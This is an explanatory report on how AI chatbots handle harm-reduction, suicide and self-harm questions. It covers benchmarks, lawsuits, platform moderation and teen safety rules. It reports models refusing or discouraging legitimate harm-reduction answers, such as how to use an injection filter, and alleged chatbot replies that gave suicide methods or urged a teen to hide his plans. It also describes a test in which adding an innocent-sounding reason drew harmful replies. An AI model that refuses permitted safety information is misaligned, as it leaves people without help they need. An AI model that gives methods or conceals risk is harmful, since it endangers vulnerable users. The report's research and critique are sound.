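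In public health, harm reduction means laws, programmes and services that reduce the damage drugs do to people's wellbeing without requiring them to stop using drugs, according to aidsmap's *Harm reduction*. IAPAC, an association of HIV care providers, says in *WHAT IS HARM REDUCTION?* that success is judged by quality of life and not necessarily by whether all drug use ends. The services include sterile needles, medicines such as methadone, take-home naloxone (which reverses opioid overdoses) and drug checking, where staff test a sample and tell the person what it contains.

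According to aidsmap, harm reduction helps prevent overdoses and reduces the spread of HIV and hepatitis B and C. IAS's *Harm reduction & HIV* calls needle programmes life-saving and cost-effective. Much of this benefit comes from supplies and medicines rather than information. Drug checking is closer to a pure information service, and it can help people who never bring in a sample. Murray reports in *Tech giants slammed for censoring party-drug alerts* that checking groups in Australia contribute to a government-funded early warning system, which paramedics and emergency departments use to prepare.

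Many people can't get harm reduction services. Naloxone and drug checking are even harder to find than needle exchanges, and fear of stigma or arrest pushes people online. Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *HRIPBench*, point out that official websites are slow to reflect changes in the drug market, while forums depend on volunteers who may not be available when someone needs an answer. Chatbots are always available, so the quality of their answers matters.

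### What people ask

| Question | What a good answer can do | How a bad answer can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Is this combination dangerous? | State the danger plainly | It reassures someone falsely |
| Are these signs of an overdose? | Get the person to call emergency services at once, and to use naloxone if opioids may be involved | It delays the call |
| Could the supply be contaminated? | Pass on a current local warning and point to drug checking | It relies on old information |
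| What will withdrawal be like? | Explain that withdrawal from alcohol and some medicines can be dangerous without medical care | It treats a medical emergency as discomfort |
| How do I come off a medicine? | Warn against stopping suddenly and involve the prescriber | It gives a confident schedule that nobody is monitoring |

A 2026 study of an addiction chatbot, *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)*, argues that questions about overdose, withdrawal and detoxification need more cautious handling, and that the chatbot should direct people to medical care instead of giving medical advice. That seems right for tapering, where a safe plan depends on the patient's history and on monitoring. It works less well for a person at a party who wants to know about a drug combination within the next ten minutes.

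*Lived Experience Not Found* (2024), a study of model advice on reactions to psychiatric medicines, counts advice as practical only if it contains at least one action the person could take, given their health, money and time. This test is also useful for drug questions, where "see a doctor" may fail it if the person has no doctor or is afraid to tell one.

### How models did on 2,160 drug questions

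Wang and colleagues built their benchmark from four harm reduction sources, including the British government's Talk to Frank service and a drug interaction chart from the volunteer project TripSit. They tested 11 models twice, first without the source material and then with relevant passages from it added to the prompt. The results below are from the first test.

| Type of question | Number | Result |
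|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about safety | 1,638 | Ten models were right 82–89% of the time, and one was right 59% of the time |
| Amounts, timings and purity | 372 | Models were often right less than 60% of the time, even when the scoring allowed an error of 50% |
| Risk level of a combination | 150 | Models tended to overestimate the risk but sometimes severely underestimated it |

The models gave valid answers to between 88.5% and 100% of the questions, and many of the failures were empty or badly formatted replies, so outright refusal was not the main problem. However, the instructions identified each question as a harm reduction question and required a fixed answer format. Ordinary users don't provide this introduction and probably get more refusals.

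A high response rate can also hide overblocking. OpenBio-70B, a medical model, responded to every yes-or-no question, but mostly with "no", so it scored only 59%. Someone who asked it about several practices, some much safer than others, would have learned almost nothing about which to avoid.

The better models were cautious too, but less so. Judging by its published scores, GPT-4.1 wrongly answered "no" about 170 times and wrongly answered "yes" only 20-odd times. Adding the source passages cut the mistaken "no" answers to about 90 but left the number of mistaken "yes" answers unchanged. If "yes" means "safe", as it does in most of the examples, the passages made the model less overcautious but no less likely to give false reassurance. However, some questions were about who should avoid a drug, and a "yes" to those could be a warning.

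False reassurance is most worrying with drug combinations. OpenAI's o4-mini described one combination as low risk under careful medical supervision, although the source rated it dangerous. The supervision condition makes the answer worse, because a person asking about street drugs will not have any supervision. Adding the source passages eliminated underestimates of risk by two or more levels but made smaller underestimates more common.

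Wang and colleagues single out one answer as dangerous because it gave a higher figure than the source for the amount needed to produce a particular effect. The source gave only a minimum, so the answer didn't strictly contradict it. But their wider finding that models are unreliable with numbers is still a good reason for a chatbot to be much more reluctant to state an amount than to say that a combination is dangerous.

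### A newer test, with refusals

In *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models* (2026), Choo, Smith and colleagues asked four chatbots 12 questions about filters that remove particles and bacteria from drugs before injection, and about where to get help in Victoria, Australia. Addiction specialists on the team wrote a 60-point checklist based on advice from established services.

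| Model | Score | Response to the question on how to use a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | Complete instructions |
| ChatGPT-4o | 77% | Instructions with some steps missing |
| DeepSeek R1 (70B version) | 22% | Refused |
| Llama 4 | 18% | Refused |

These scores measure completeness, so they don't distinguish a refusal from a wrong answer. DeepSeek R1 at one point discouraged using any filter because of risks such as infection, although filters are meant to reduce infections. A person who gets a refusal may look elsewhere, but one who believes this answer might inject without a filter.

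The DeepSeek result also shows how much the setting can matter. Apparently the same 70B version answered 99.9% of Wang and colleagues' yes-or-no questions. Injection may be a more sensitive subject, or the harm reduction instructions may have made the model more willing to answer. Since this version is built on one of Meta's Llama models, its score is weak evidence of how DeepSeek's own chatbot would respond.

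The chatbots' local knowledge also varied. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini found services in two regional towns, Llama 4 suggested services in Melbourne, and DeepSeek R1 cited North American sources. Choo and colleagues collected the answers in July 2025, though the study came out in October 2026. They wrote clear questions without slang, asked no follow-ups and knew which chatbot they were scoring.

Neither test measured what people did with the answers. The review *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* found no studies of language models as dedicated harm reduction tools in addiction care. So it isn't known whether people who get better answers from a chatbot have fewer overdoses.

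### Two deaths and what the families allege

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, a year later. According to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), the parents say ChatGPT encouraged him to take a prescription anti-anxiety drug for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. They attribute his death to the combination of that drug, kratom and alcohol.

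The teenager's mother says ChatGPT at first told him that it couldn't give guidance on substance use and referred him elsewhere, according to Fox News' *OpenAI faces lawsuit over murder-suicide involving ChatGPT*. The parents say it later became what the complaint calls an "illicit drug coach". They also allege that OpenAI deliberately removed safety measures to keep users engaged (PPC Land, 2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI faces grim lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role in teen overdose* reports that OpenAI denies wrongdoing, says the model involved is no longer available, and says ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

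The second case concerns a prescribed medicine. Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died in February 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that her parents sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that the taper contributed to her death.

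The deaths are confirmed, but what caused them is alleged by the families. If true, the allegations describe different failures. In Nelson's case, a filter on illegal drugs might have stopped the conversation, though a plain warning about the combination might have served him better. Such a filter would probably have missed Wan's question, which involved nothing illegal. Neither family claims that the user wanted to hurt anyone, so a check for misuse intent would have done little in either case.

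### When an imperfect answer is better than a refusal

The lawsuits are a serious argument for refusing, since a chatbot that refuses can't tell anyone that a deadly combination is safe. But people who get a refusal may still take the drugs. Whether answering does more good than refusing depends on how many people would take them anyway, how persuasive a warning is and how often the chatbot gets it wrong.

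Suppose that 100 people ask about a combination that is in fact dangerous, and that 60 of them take it if the chatbot refuses. A correct warning lowers this to 30, while false reassurance raises it to 90. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, the expected number is

0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 90 = 33

which is far better than 60. On these invented figures, answering beats refusing as long as the chatbot is right more than half the time. Warnings may be much less persuasive than that, however. If a correct one lowers the number only from 60 to 54, the chatbot has to be right at least 83% of the time.

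GPT-4.1 wrongly answered "yes" to 20-odd questions, about 3% of those whose correct answer was "no". That rate would meet either threshold if it also held for dangerous combinations, but Wang and colleagues' results don't establish that it does. The calculation also treats each question as separate. Nelson allegedly used ChatGPT for drug advice over many months, and a chatbot that answers every question accurately could still make drug use feel routine and supervised.

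A reasonable policy might be to warn about dangerous drug combinations, explain the signs of an overdose and refer people to drug checking services, but decline to plan doses or tapering schedules. Some harm reduction workers would find this too restrictive, because advice to take less is part of how they prevent overdoses.

### Drug warnings that social platforms removed

People with test results write the posts from drug-checking services, so there is no risk of a model inventing an answer. Platforms have removed such posts anyway. In April 2026 the Australian Injecting and Illicit Drug Users League protested in *Pill Testing Groups Silenced by Meta and TikTok* that automated moderation was treating health alerts as promotion of drug use.

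Before a Canberra festival in December 2025, Pill Testing Australia posted a warning about strong MDMA and nitazenes, a group of very potent synthetic opioids. Meta removed the post three days before the event and rejected an appeal. In New Zealand, KnowYourStuffNZ had its Facebook page taken down repeatedly, and its communications lead was permanently banned after a warning that sellers were passing off a high-risk stimulant as MDMA. Restoring such alerts late is of little use, since the people they are for may already have taken the drug.

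AIVL represents the affected groups, and its list of cases can't show how often platforms remove this kind of post. Murray's report doesn't include a response from either company. The cause is uncertain, although the pattern fits a topic-level filter that makes little use of context. Steph Tzanetis of Pill Testing Australia told Murray that her organisation takes care to follow the platforms' guidelines. In Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Social Media Giants are Deleting Lifesaving Drug Warnings*, AIVL's Molly Howes said that TikTok had banned and reinstated AIVL several times without consistent reasons.

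The written rules may be part of the problem. An article about Instagram in Filter, a drug policy magazine, quoted an older rule that barred people from admitting to personal drug use "unless in the recovery context". Under such a rule, people who still use drugs can't talk about their experience, even to warn others, although people who have stopped can. Gomes and Sultan (2024), in *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms*, compared the guidelines of five platforms and found TikTok less restrictive about harm reduction than Instagram. The bans in Australia suggest this difference may have narrowed.

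Drug dealers advertising on platforms is a real problem for the companies. According to VICE's *Facebook Is Deleting Valuable Drug Harm Reduction Groups*, Facebook cited the sale of regulated goods when it deleted Sesh Safety, a group that offered drug safety advice in real time. The group's founder denied that it had helped anyone sell drugs. AIVL wants Australia's online safety regulator to make the companies restore the accounts, and wants a human to review posts by public health organisations before automated systems remove them. Human review could work well for these organisations because they are few and easy to identify, but it wouldn't help an ordinary user who posts a warning about a bad batch.

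### Written rules at OpenAI and NVIDIA

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec said that people should have easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information" from its consumer products, including ChatGPT. OpenAI encouraged developers building on its models to do the same but didn't require it. A drug charity's chatbot and a homework app could therefore handle the same drug question very differently.

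That edition also separated two kinds of danger. It classed wrong medication doses as "execution errors", which a model should reduce by checking facts, expressing uncertainty and giving people what they need to decide for themselves. It treated self-harm instructions as harmful even if accurate, and a model asked for them should refuse or give a safe completion.

Under the October 2026 edition, models should take into account the foreseeable consequences of their actions, according to Newsroom America. This guidance supports telling a drug user which combinations are dangerous. A developer's filter that relies on OpenAI's "illicit" moderation label might still block that answer.

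NVIDIA's Aegis policy, which Ghosh and colleagues wrote for guardrails rather than for a particular chatbot, bars assisting drug use but allows general information about drugs' effects and even their manufacture, as long as it doesn't give step-by-step instructions. Read literally, the policy would let a chatbot outline how a drug is made but might stop it from explaining how to use a filter, because that assists drug use. A warning about combining drugs is easier to defend as information about effects.

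## Misuse and danger that filters miss

A filter can miss a dangerous message for at least three reasons. The writer may hide a harmful purpose behind an innocent one, or may be in danger but only hint at it. The danger may also appear only when someone reads many messages together. Banning the whole subject would help far more with some of these problems than with others.

### Requests with an innocent reason attached

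In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's safe completions with 30 prompts, ten each on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and substance use. After the chatbot's first reply, the testers added a short, innocent-sounding reason for the request and recorded the next reply. Stamatis and colleagues repeated the test on Ash and six general models, running each prompt 100 times. A language model classified each reply as potentially harmful or not. The table gives the percentage of potentially harmful replies before and after the stated reason.

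| Model | Suicide and self-harm | Eating disorders | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.4 → 10 | 8 → 18 | 10 → 9 |
| GPT-5 | 12 → 13 | 18 → 34 | 31 → 45 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44 → 54 | 58 → 83 | 54 → 69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29 → 23 | 54 → 52 | 45 → 43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 → 11 | 40 → 54 | 20 → 36 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13 → 30 | 35 → 80 | 4 → 43 |
| Kimi K2 | 13 → 58 | 38 → 91 | 25 → 78 |

The harmful share rose in 17 of the 21 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with its share falling slightly on all three subjects. The stated reason apparently didn't make it more likely to give harmful answers, but it gave them so often to begin with that it still did worse than GPT-5 on self-harm and eating disorders.

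Some of the increases may have little to do with the reason itself. It always came in a second message, and the researchers didn't test what happens when a user simply asks again. The judge's definition of harm also affects the results, especially for drugs, where some answers counted as harmful may be ones that a harm reduction worker would defend.

All the models did almost perfectly on two other tests in the same paper. One used plainly unsafe requests, and the other used longer conversations that tried to extract self-harm or suicide methods by changing the claimed purpose. Companies seem to have trained their models well against blatant requests and familiar tricks. The remaining failures are probably in requests that sound less extreme.

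The test also counted how often a chatbot offered to continue, which the campaign group regards as pushing people to stay engaged. On self-harm, GPT-5 did this in 20% of its first replies and 88% of its replies after the user stated a reason for asking. Whether this is bad depends on what the chatbot offers, and the published percentages combine invitations to keep talking, which the therapists who tested OLMo wanted, with offers to expand on a harmful answer.

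A topic-level filter would have done better on this test because it ignores users' reasons, so an invented reason can't change its decision. It might still miss some eating disorder prompts, since a harmful request can look like an ordinary question about dieting. It would also block people whose reasons are true. Ash, the model with the lowest overall rate of harmful answers, also rarely gave the yearly number of US suicides.

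A system could get most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks by checking its answers instead of users' questions. A journalist writing about eating disorders needs to know the warning signs and treatments, but doesn't need instructions that would make someone's illness worse. If the system withholds those instructions from everyone, it doesn't have to work out whether the user is really writing an article.

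### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) says he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, later confided in it about his anxiety, and from January 2025 received information about suicide methods from it. It also alleges that when he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden.

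PPC Land reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm over about seven months, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The parents say that no safety protocol ended the conversations or directed him to human help. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports an allegation that OpenAI used its technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do so for self-harm.

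If these figures are right, detection was not the main problem. A single flag on a general chatbot is probably a false alarm, but hundreds on one account are much harder to dismiss. Even a system that acted only above 90% confidence would have had 23 chances to intervene.

OpenAI answered the complaint from Adam Raine's family in November 2025. It called his death a tragedy but said his full chat history showed that ChatGPT hadn't caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

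The two sides' claims about referrals may be compatible. The model could have written a hotline number into its replies many times while no separate system stepped in. In that case, the dispute is partly about whether a referral is still a suitable response after someone has seen it more than 100 times.

OpenAI also argues that he misused the product. According to Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide*, the company says that its terms bar under-18s from using ChatGPT without parental consent and forbid using it for suicide or self-harm, and that he found ways around the warnings. Tech Policy Press describes allegations that he had told ChatGPT about several suicide attempts and sent it photos of injuries. If he got around the warnings by giving innocent purposes for his questions, those disclosures were good reason to doubt his explanations, and a context-aware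 filter could have taken them into account.

The parents also blame changes in OpenAI's policy. They say ChatGPT originally refused when users asked about self-harm. In May 2024, according to the complaint, OpenAI instructed the model instead to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, the company allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its category of disallowed content. Adam's messages containing self-harm language then increased tenfold, though a worsening crisis could have caused that increase under any policy. OpenAI, however, has said that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond supportively.

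The complaint calls the newer instructions contradictory because they required the chatbot to keep talking about self-harm without reinforcing it. Doing both is difficult, but Transluce's results suggest that recent models mostly manage it.

No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, including this one, be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In the latest reported step, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' legal leadership in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Plaintiffs keep filing other suits, including eight that state attorneys general filed in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week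 of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that Adam's parents want ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when suicide or self-harm methods come up. This is a topic-level rule, though narrower than a ban on all discussion of suicide. If the complaint is accurate, the rule would have cut off information about methods months before Adam died. Refusing to give that information while continuing to talk would also have cut it off.

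The best argument for also ending the conversation is that a chatbot can take the place of people who could help. Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her parents, her best friend or her therapist. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, though nobody knows whether she contacted it. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to others. Ending the conversation might have pushed her toward them or left her telling nobody at all. We can't tell from her case or Adam's which outcome is more common.

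### When the danger is to someone else

OpenAI's word "misuse" fits better when a user wants to hurt another person. Someone might ask a chatbot to write messages encouraging a classmate to self-harm and claim the messages are for a story.

A topic-level filter would stop a request for a message telling a named person to hurt themselves, if the request mentioned self-harm. It would also stop someone who wanted help writing to a suicidal friend. Checking the drafted message works better in both cases, because the first message is dangerous whatever reason the user gives for it, and a message comforting a friend isn't.

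British law requires online services to deal with the encouragement of serious self-harm, but Peart and colleagues note that general-purpose AI assistants have so far fallen outside the Online Safety Act's narrow definitions.

Other harmful plans may never mention a sensitive subject. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, saying her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. The company said it acted when it first learned of the situation, while her lawyer said it had refused to act for months. A judge kept the account blocked.

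A filter for suicide and drugs wouldn't catch a stalker who asks for help wording an email. Reports from victims can supply the context that such requests lack, so companies need a quick way to receive them. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a related argument in OpenAI's defence against a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

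### Danger that people only hint at

People in distress often ask a factual question without saying why, or describe how they feel without using the word "suicide". *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al., 2026) tested how five models respond to messages from people who may be in one of six kinds of crisis: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking.

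The researchers drew 2,046 test messages from 12 public collections of mental health conversations and forum posts, some of them synthetic. GPT-4o mini, which had agreed with four human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, sorted the messages into the six categories or "no crisis". It sorted 2,044 of them consistently and labeled 1,231 of those "no crisis".

Each model answered every message three times, with no earlier conversation. GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), and the table shows how often answers scored 1.

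| Model | All messages | Self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | At most 1.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The overall rates look reassuring mainly because 60% of the messages showed no crisis. Self-harm messages made up only 7% of the test but accounted for about 73 of Grok 4 Fast's 171 harmful answers. Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Scout often began these answers with a warning or a suggestion to see a professional, then gave the harmful information anyway. A check that looked only for a hotline number might have passed some of these answers.

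GPT-4o mini more often erred in the opposite direction, saying that it couldn't provide the help the person needed and suggesting a mental health professional. About 27% of its answers to suicidal thoughts got a middling score, largely because of stock replies like this. GPT-4o mini also did the scoring, but it gave its own answers the lowest average of the five, so the scores don't seem to have been biased in its favour. Its scores were within one point of the human experts' scores 84% of the time, while the two experts were within one point of each other 95% of the time.

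Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues concluded from reading the answers that all five models struggled with indirect or ambiguous messages and with requests for information. The models were more likely to treat these as neutral factual questions and give dangerous details, even though they could label such a message as a sign of crisis when asked to classify it. This conclusion is based on examples, and the rates in the table don't separate direct messages from indirect ones.

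Peart and colleagues cite a study in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit statements of suicidal thoughts but 51.9% of implicit ones. In another study, users hinted at suicide through details that suggest it in a particular culture. GPT-4o mini mentioned the risk in 5.6% of its replies and GPT-5 in 41.7%.

Most of the models in the crisis evaluation are small or fairly old, so current flagship models may do considerably better. Some of the test messages are also impossible to judge fairly. A question about a medicine's dangers could come from a suicidal person, a nurse or a parent deciding what to lock away, and a reader often can't tell which from one message.

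For that kind of question, a topic-level filter has an advantage over an intent-level one because it can detect the dangerous subject even when the intention is hidden. But it would also keep the parent from getting help. A good answer could explain how to store the medicine safely and what to do after an accidental overdose, without giving figures that would help someone plan a suicide.

A topic-level filter does much worse when a person hints at danger without naming it. Someone who writes that their family would manage fine without them has used no word on the filter's list. Adding "family" to the list would be absurd, so a system has to interpret the sentence to recognize the possible danger.

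### The same signs together or spread out

A model that interprets single sentences well may still fail to put several of them together. To test this, Peart and colleagues worked with three mental health support workers in London to write nine scenarios covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, each at three levels of seriousness.

Every scenario used the same 21 user messages about everyday tasks, such as cooking and replying to a friend. In the depression scenario, the user also mentioned withdrawing from people, trouble concentrating, poor appetite, low motivation and poor sleep. These five signs appeared either together in the last message or one at a time in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations and graded the reply to the last message in each.

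The grades ran from ignoring the distress, through sympathy and suggestions of support, to putting the person's safety before their task. For each scenario, two of the support workers chose the response they would expect, and when they disagreed, the researchers used the weaker choice as the standard. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for signs given together and the second is for signs spread out.

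| Model | Met the support workers' standard | At least gently suggested support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% → 3% | 100% → 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% → 3% | 96% → 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% → 6% | 100% → 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% → 4% | 94% → 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% → 59% | 100% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% → 87% | 100% → 99% |

The second column helps explain the very low scores. GPT-5.5 usually noticed something was wrong when the signs were spread out, but its suggestions were weaker than the support workers wanted. They expected more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. Grok 4.3 didn't acknowledge the distress at all in 57% of those conversations.

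When the signs were spread out, only one of the support workers lowered the response they expected, and only in one scenario. So it is hard to defend the models' weaker replies as a sensible reaction to weaker evidence.

The test did not, however, penalize needless interruptions. A reply passed if it was at least as strong as the standard, so a model that interrupted every conversation to discuss the user's safety would have scored 100%. Peart and colleagues acknowledge that future tests should include mild remarks that don't together point to a problem, such as a mention of one late night. Until someone runs that test, it's unclear how many needless interruptions come with Claude Opus 5's higher score.

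A Claude model also graded the replies, which could have favoured the two Claude models tested. But one of the researchers checked 80 replies without knowing how the signs had appeared and agreed closely with the grader. The models ran without reasoning, system prompts, memory or product classifiers, so the result doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's statement to NPR that ChatGPT can recognise warning signs that emerge over time.

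Peart and colleagues suggest two explanations for the difference between models. Companies may concentrate on explicit crises because a reply to a clear statement is easier to specify, test and defend. They may also give their models different instructions about bringing up a user's wellbeing when the user has asked for something else. Anthropic's guidelines encourage Claude to volunteer information the user would want, while the Model Spec in force at the time said ChatGPT must not override the user's request. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test either.

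A topic-level filter would have missed most of this, because poor sleep and a small appetite aren't on any list of banned subjects. Adding them would interrupt far too many ordinary conversations. Suppose each of the five signs turns up in 10% of ordinary conversations, independently of the others. A filter that acted on any one of them would interrupt 41% of conversations, while one that required all five would interrupt about one in 100,000. In practice the second figure would be higher, because signs such as poor sleep and poor appetite often occur together. The calculation still shows why a filter has to detect the combination, which a list of subjects can't do.

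Looking for combinations reduces privacy, because the system must store small personal details that the user mentioned in passing. Peart and colleagues propose an optional mode in which users agree to let an assistant track signs of distress across conversations. That would respect people's choices, but those who most need it may be the least likely to turn it on.

### A search for help on TikTok

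Recommendation systems also build a profile of each user from many small signals, usually to decide what to show next. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) tested whether TikTok treats someone looking for help differently from someone expressing distress. They ran 30 new accounts for a week in January 2026 and collected 8,727 recommended videos. Half the accounts began with searches for help with depression or mental health, and the other half with searches expressing loneliness and depression.

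Software then made some accounts linger on mental health videos, some skip them, and some watch every video for about the same time. Mental health videos made up around 45% of each day's recommendations for the accounts that lingered, 11–13% for those that skipped, and 16–20% for the rest. The first search had little effect on these percentages.

Among the accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help got more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress got the reverse. But both groups kept getting potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm. Skipping mental health videos reduced the number of potentially harmful ones but did not make the remaining videos noticeably safer.

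"Potentially harmful" is a broad label here. Its largest categories were relentlessly positive advice and videos that encourage self-diagnosis, both much less alarming than encouragement to self-harm. The labelling software was also only moderately accurate, scoring about 65% on a combined measure of precision and recall for harmful content in a sample of 100 videos checked by one person. The comparison between accounts is more reliable than the totals if the software made similar mistakes for each group.

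TikTok's system seems to have made the same error as a topic-level filter, but in the opposite direction. It apparently treated a search for help as interest in the subject and supplied more of everything related to it. Blocking all mental health videos from recommendations would have protected these accounts from the harmful ones. This would do less harm than a chatbot refusing a question, because nobody asked for a recommended video and people could still search for the subject. It would still harm those who would never have searched but might have come across a helpline or useful advice by chance.

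## Blanket limits for minors and the laws behind them

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec so that its models would rely more on good judgement about what people intend and value. A day later, the company said ChatGPT would give teenagers less operational detail about weapons and security systems, even in chats with no sign that the user plans to hurt anyone, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). These limits apply regardless of a teenager's intent, even though OpenAI is asking its models to pay more attention to intent in general.

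Part of the reason, according to Altman (2025) in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, is that OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers but wants to give adults as much freedom as it can without causing harm. OpenAI was also under outside pressure. According to Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers*, Altman published this three weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued the company, when other makers of AI companions were facing lawsuits and European regulators had opened inquiries.

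### What the companies put off limits

In 2025 Meta said it would block its chatbots from talking to teenagers about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, according to the BBC's *Meta to stop its AI chatbots from talking to teens about suicide*. The chatbots direct teenagers to expert resources instead, TribLive reported. Meta called the limits an extra precaution and also cut off teenagers' access to some user-made characters, according to Engadget's *Meta is re-training its AI so it won't discuss self-harm*.

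Meta's rule is a topic-level filter for one age group. Read literally, it would give a 15-year-old who is worried about a friend the same list of resources as one who asks for a method. Tests by Common Sense Media, a US group that studies children's use of technology, found that Meta AI helped teenagers plan dangerous activities while dismissing legitimate requests for support. The rule should reduce the first problem, but on the banned subjects it could make the second worse unless the resources are good enough to replace a conversation.

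Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, went further in November 2025, when it ended open-ended chat on all subjects for under-18s and offered them tools for making stories instead. Two months later, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits that several families had brought over teenagers' suicides, according to Peart and colleagues.

OpenAI's rule has changed the most. In September 2025, Altman wrote that the company would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with under-18s, even in creative writing. ChatGPT would refuse to help a 17-year-old write a short story in which a character dies by suicide, though it could still help an adult.

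By December the wording was softer. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) told the model to "take extra care when discussing" self-harm and suicide with teenagers, which is incompatible with refusing to discuss them. The model should offer safer alternatives, encourage teenagers to seek support offline, and urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line if the risk is imminent.

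The current version, ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says it has protections for higher-risk subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders while "preserving the ability to learn, create, and explore". So the flat ban of September 2025 no longer seems to apply in that form. Some of it may survive for fiction, because a list of restricted content from January 2026 includes "depictions of self-harm". OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* still describes the teen rules partly in terms of "harmful topics", so much depends on how the company trains the model.

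The October weapons rule is narrower than a subject ban because teenagers can still ask about preventing or de-escalating violence and get help reaching a trusted adult. The rule is closer to a safe completion that doesn't depend on the user's purpose. A similar rule for suicide would withhold information about methods from every teenager but let them talk about how they feel.

### How ChatGPT estimates age

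A company can apply a rule for teenagers only as accurately as it can identify them. Many teenagers could avoid the rule by giving a false date of birth, so ChatGPT also estimates age from how people use it. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the signals include general topics of conversation, the times of day a person is active and how long the account has existed. If the system predicts that a user may be under 18, it switches the account to the teen version, even if the user has given an adult's date of birth. It also defaults to the teen version when it isn't confident.

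OpenAI's descriptions of the system include no error rates, but a hypothetical example shows how adults could make up a large share of the accounts in teen mode. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers, and the system correctly identifies 90% of them but misclassifies 5% of adults. It would put 90 teenagers and 45 adults in teen mode, so adults would hold one in three of those accounts. Defaulting to teen mode in doubtful cases would probably raise that share.

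An adult whose account is placed under ChatGPT's teen protections gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. They can verify it through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or, in Italy, possibly both. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once the person is verified as an adult, ChatGPT removes the teen protections and stops predicting their age.

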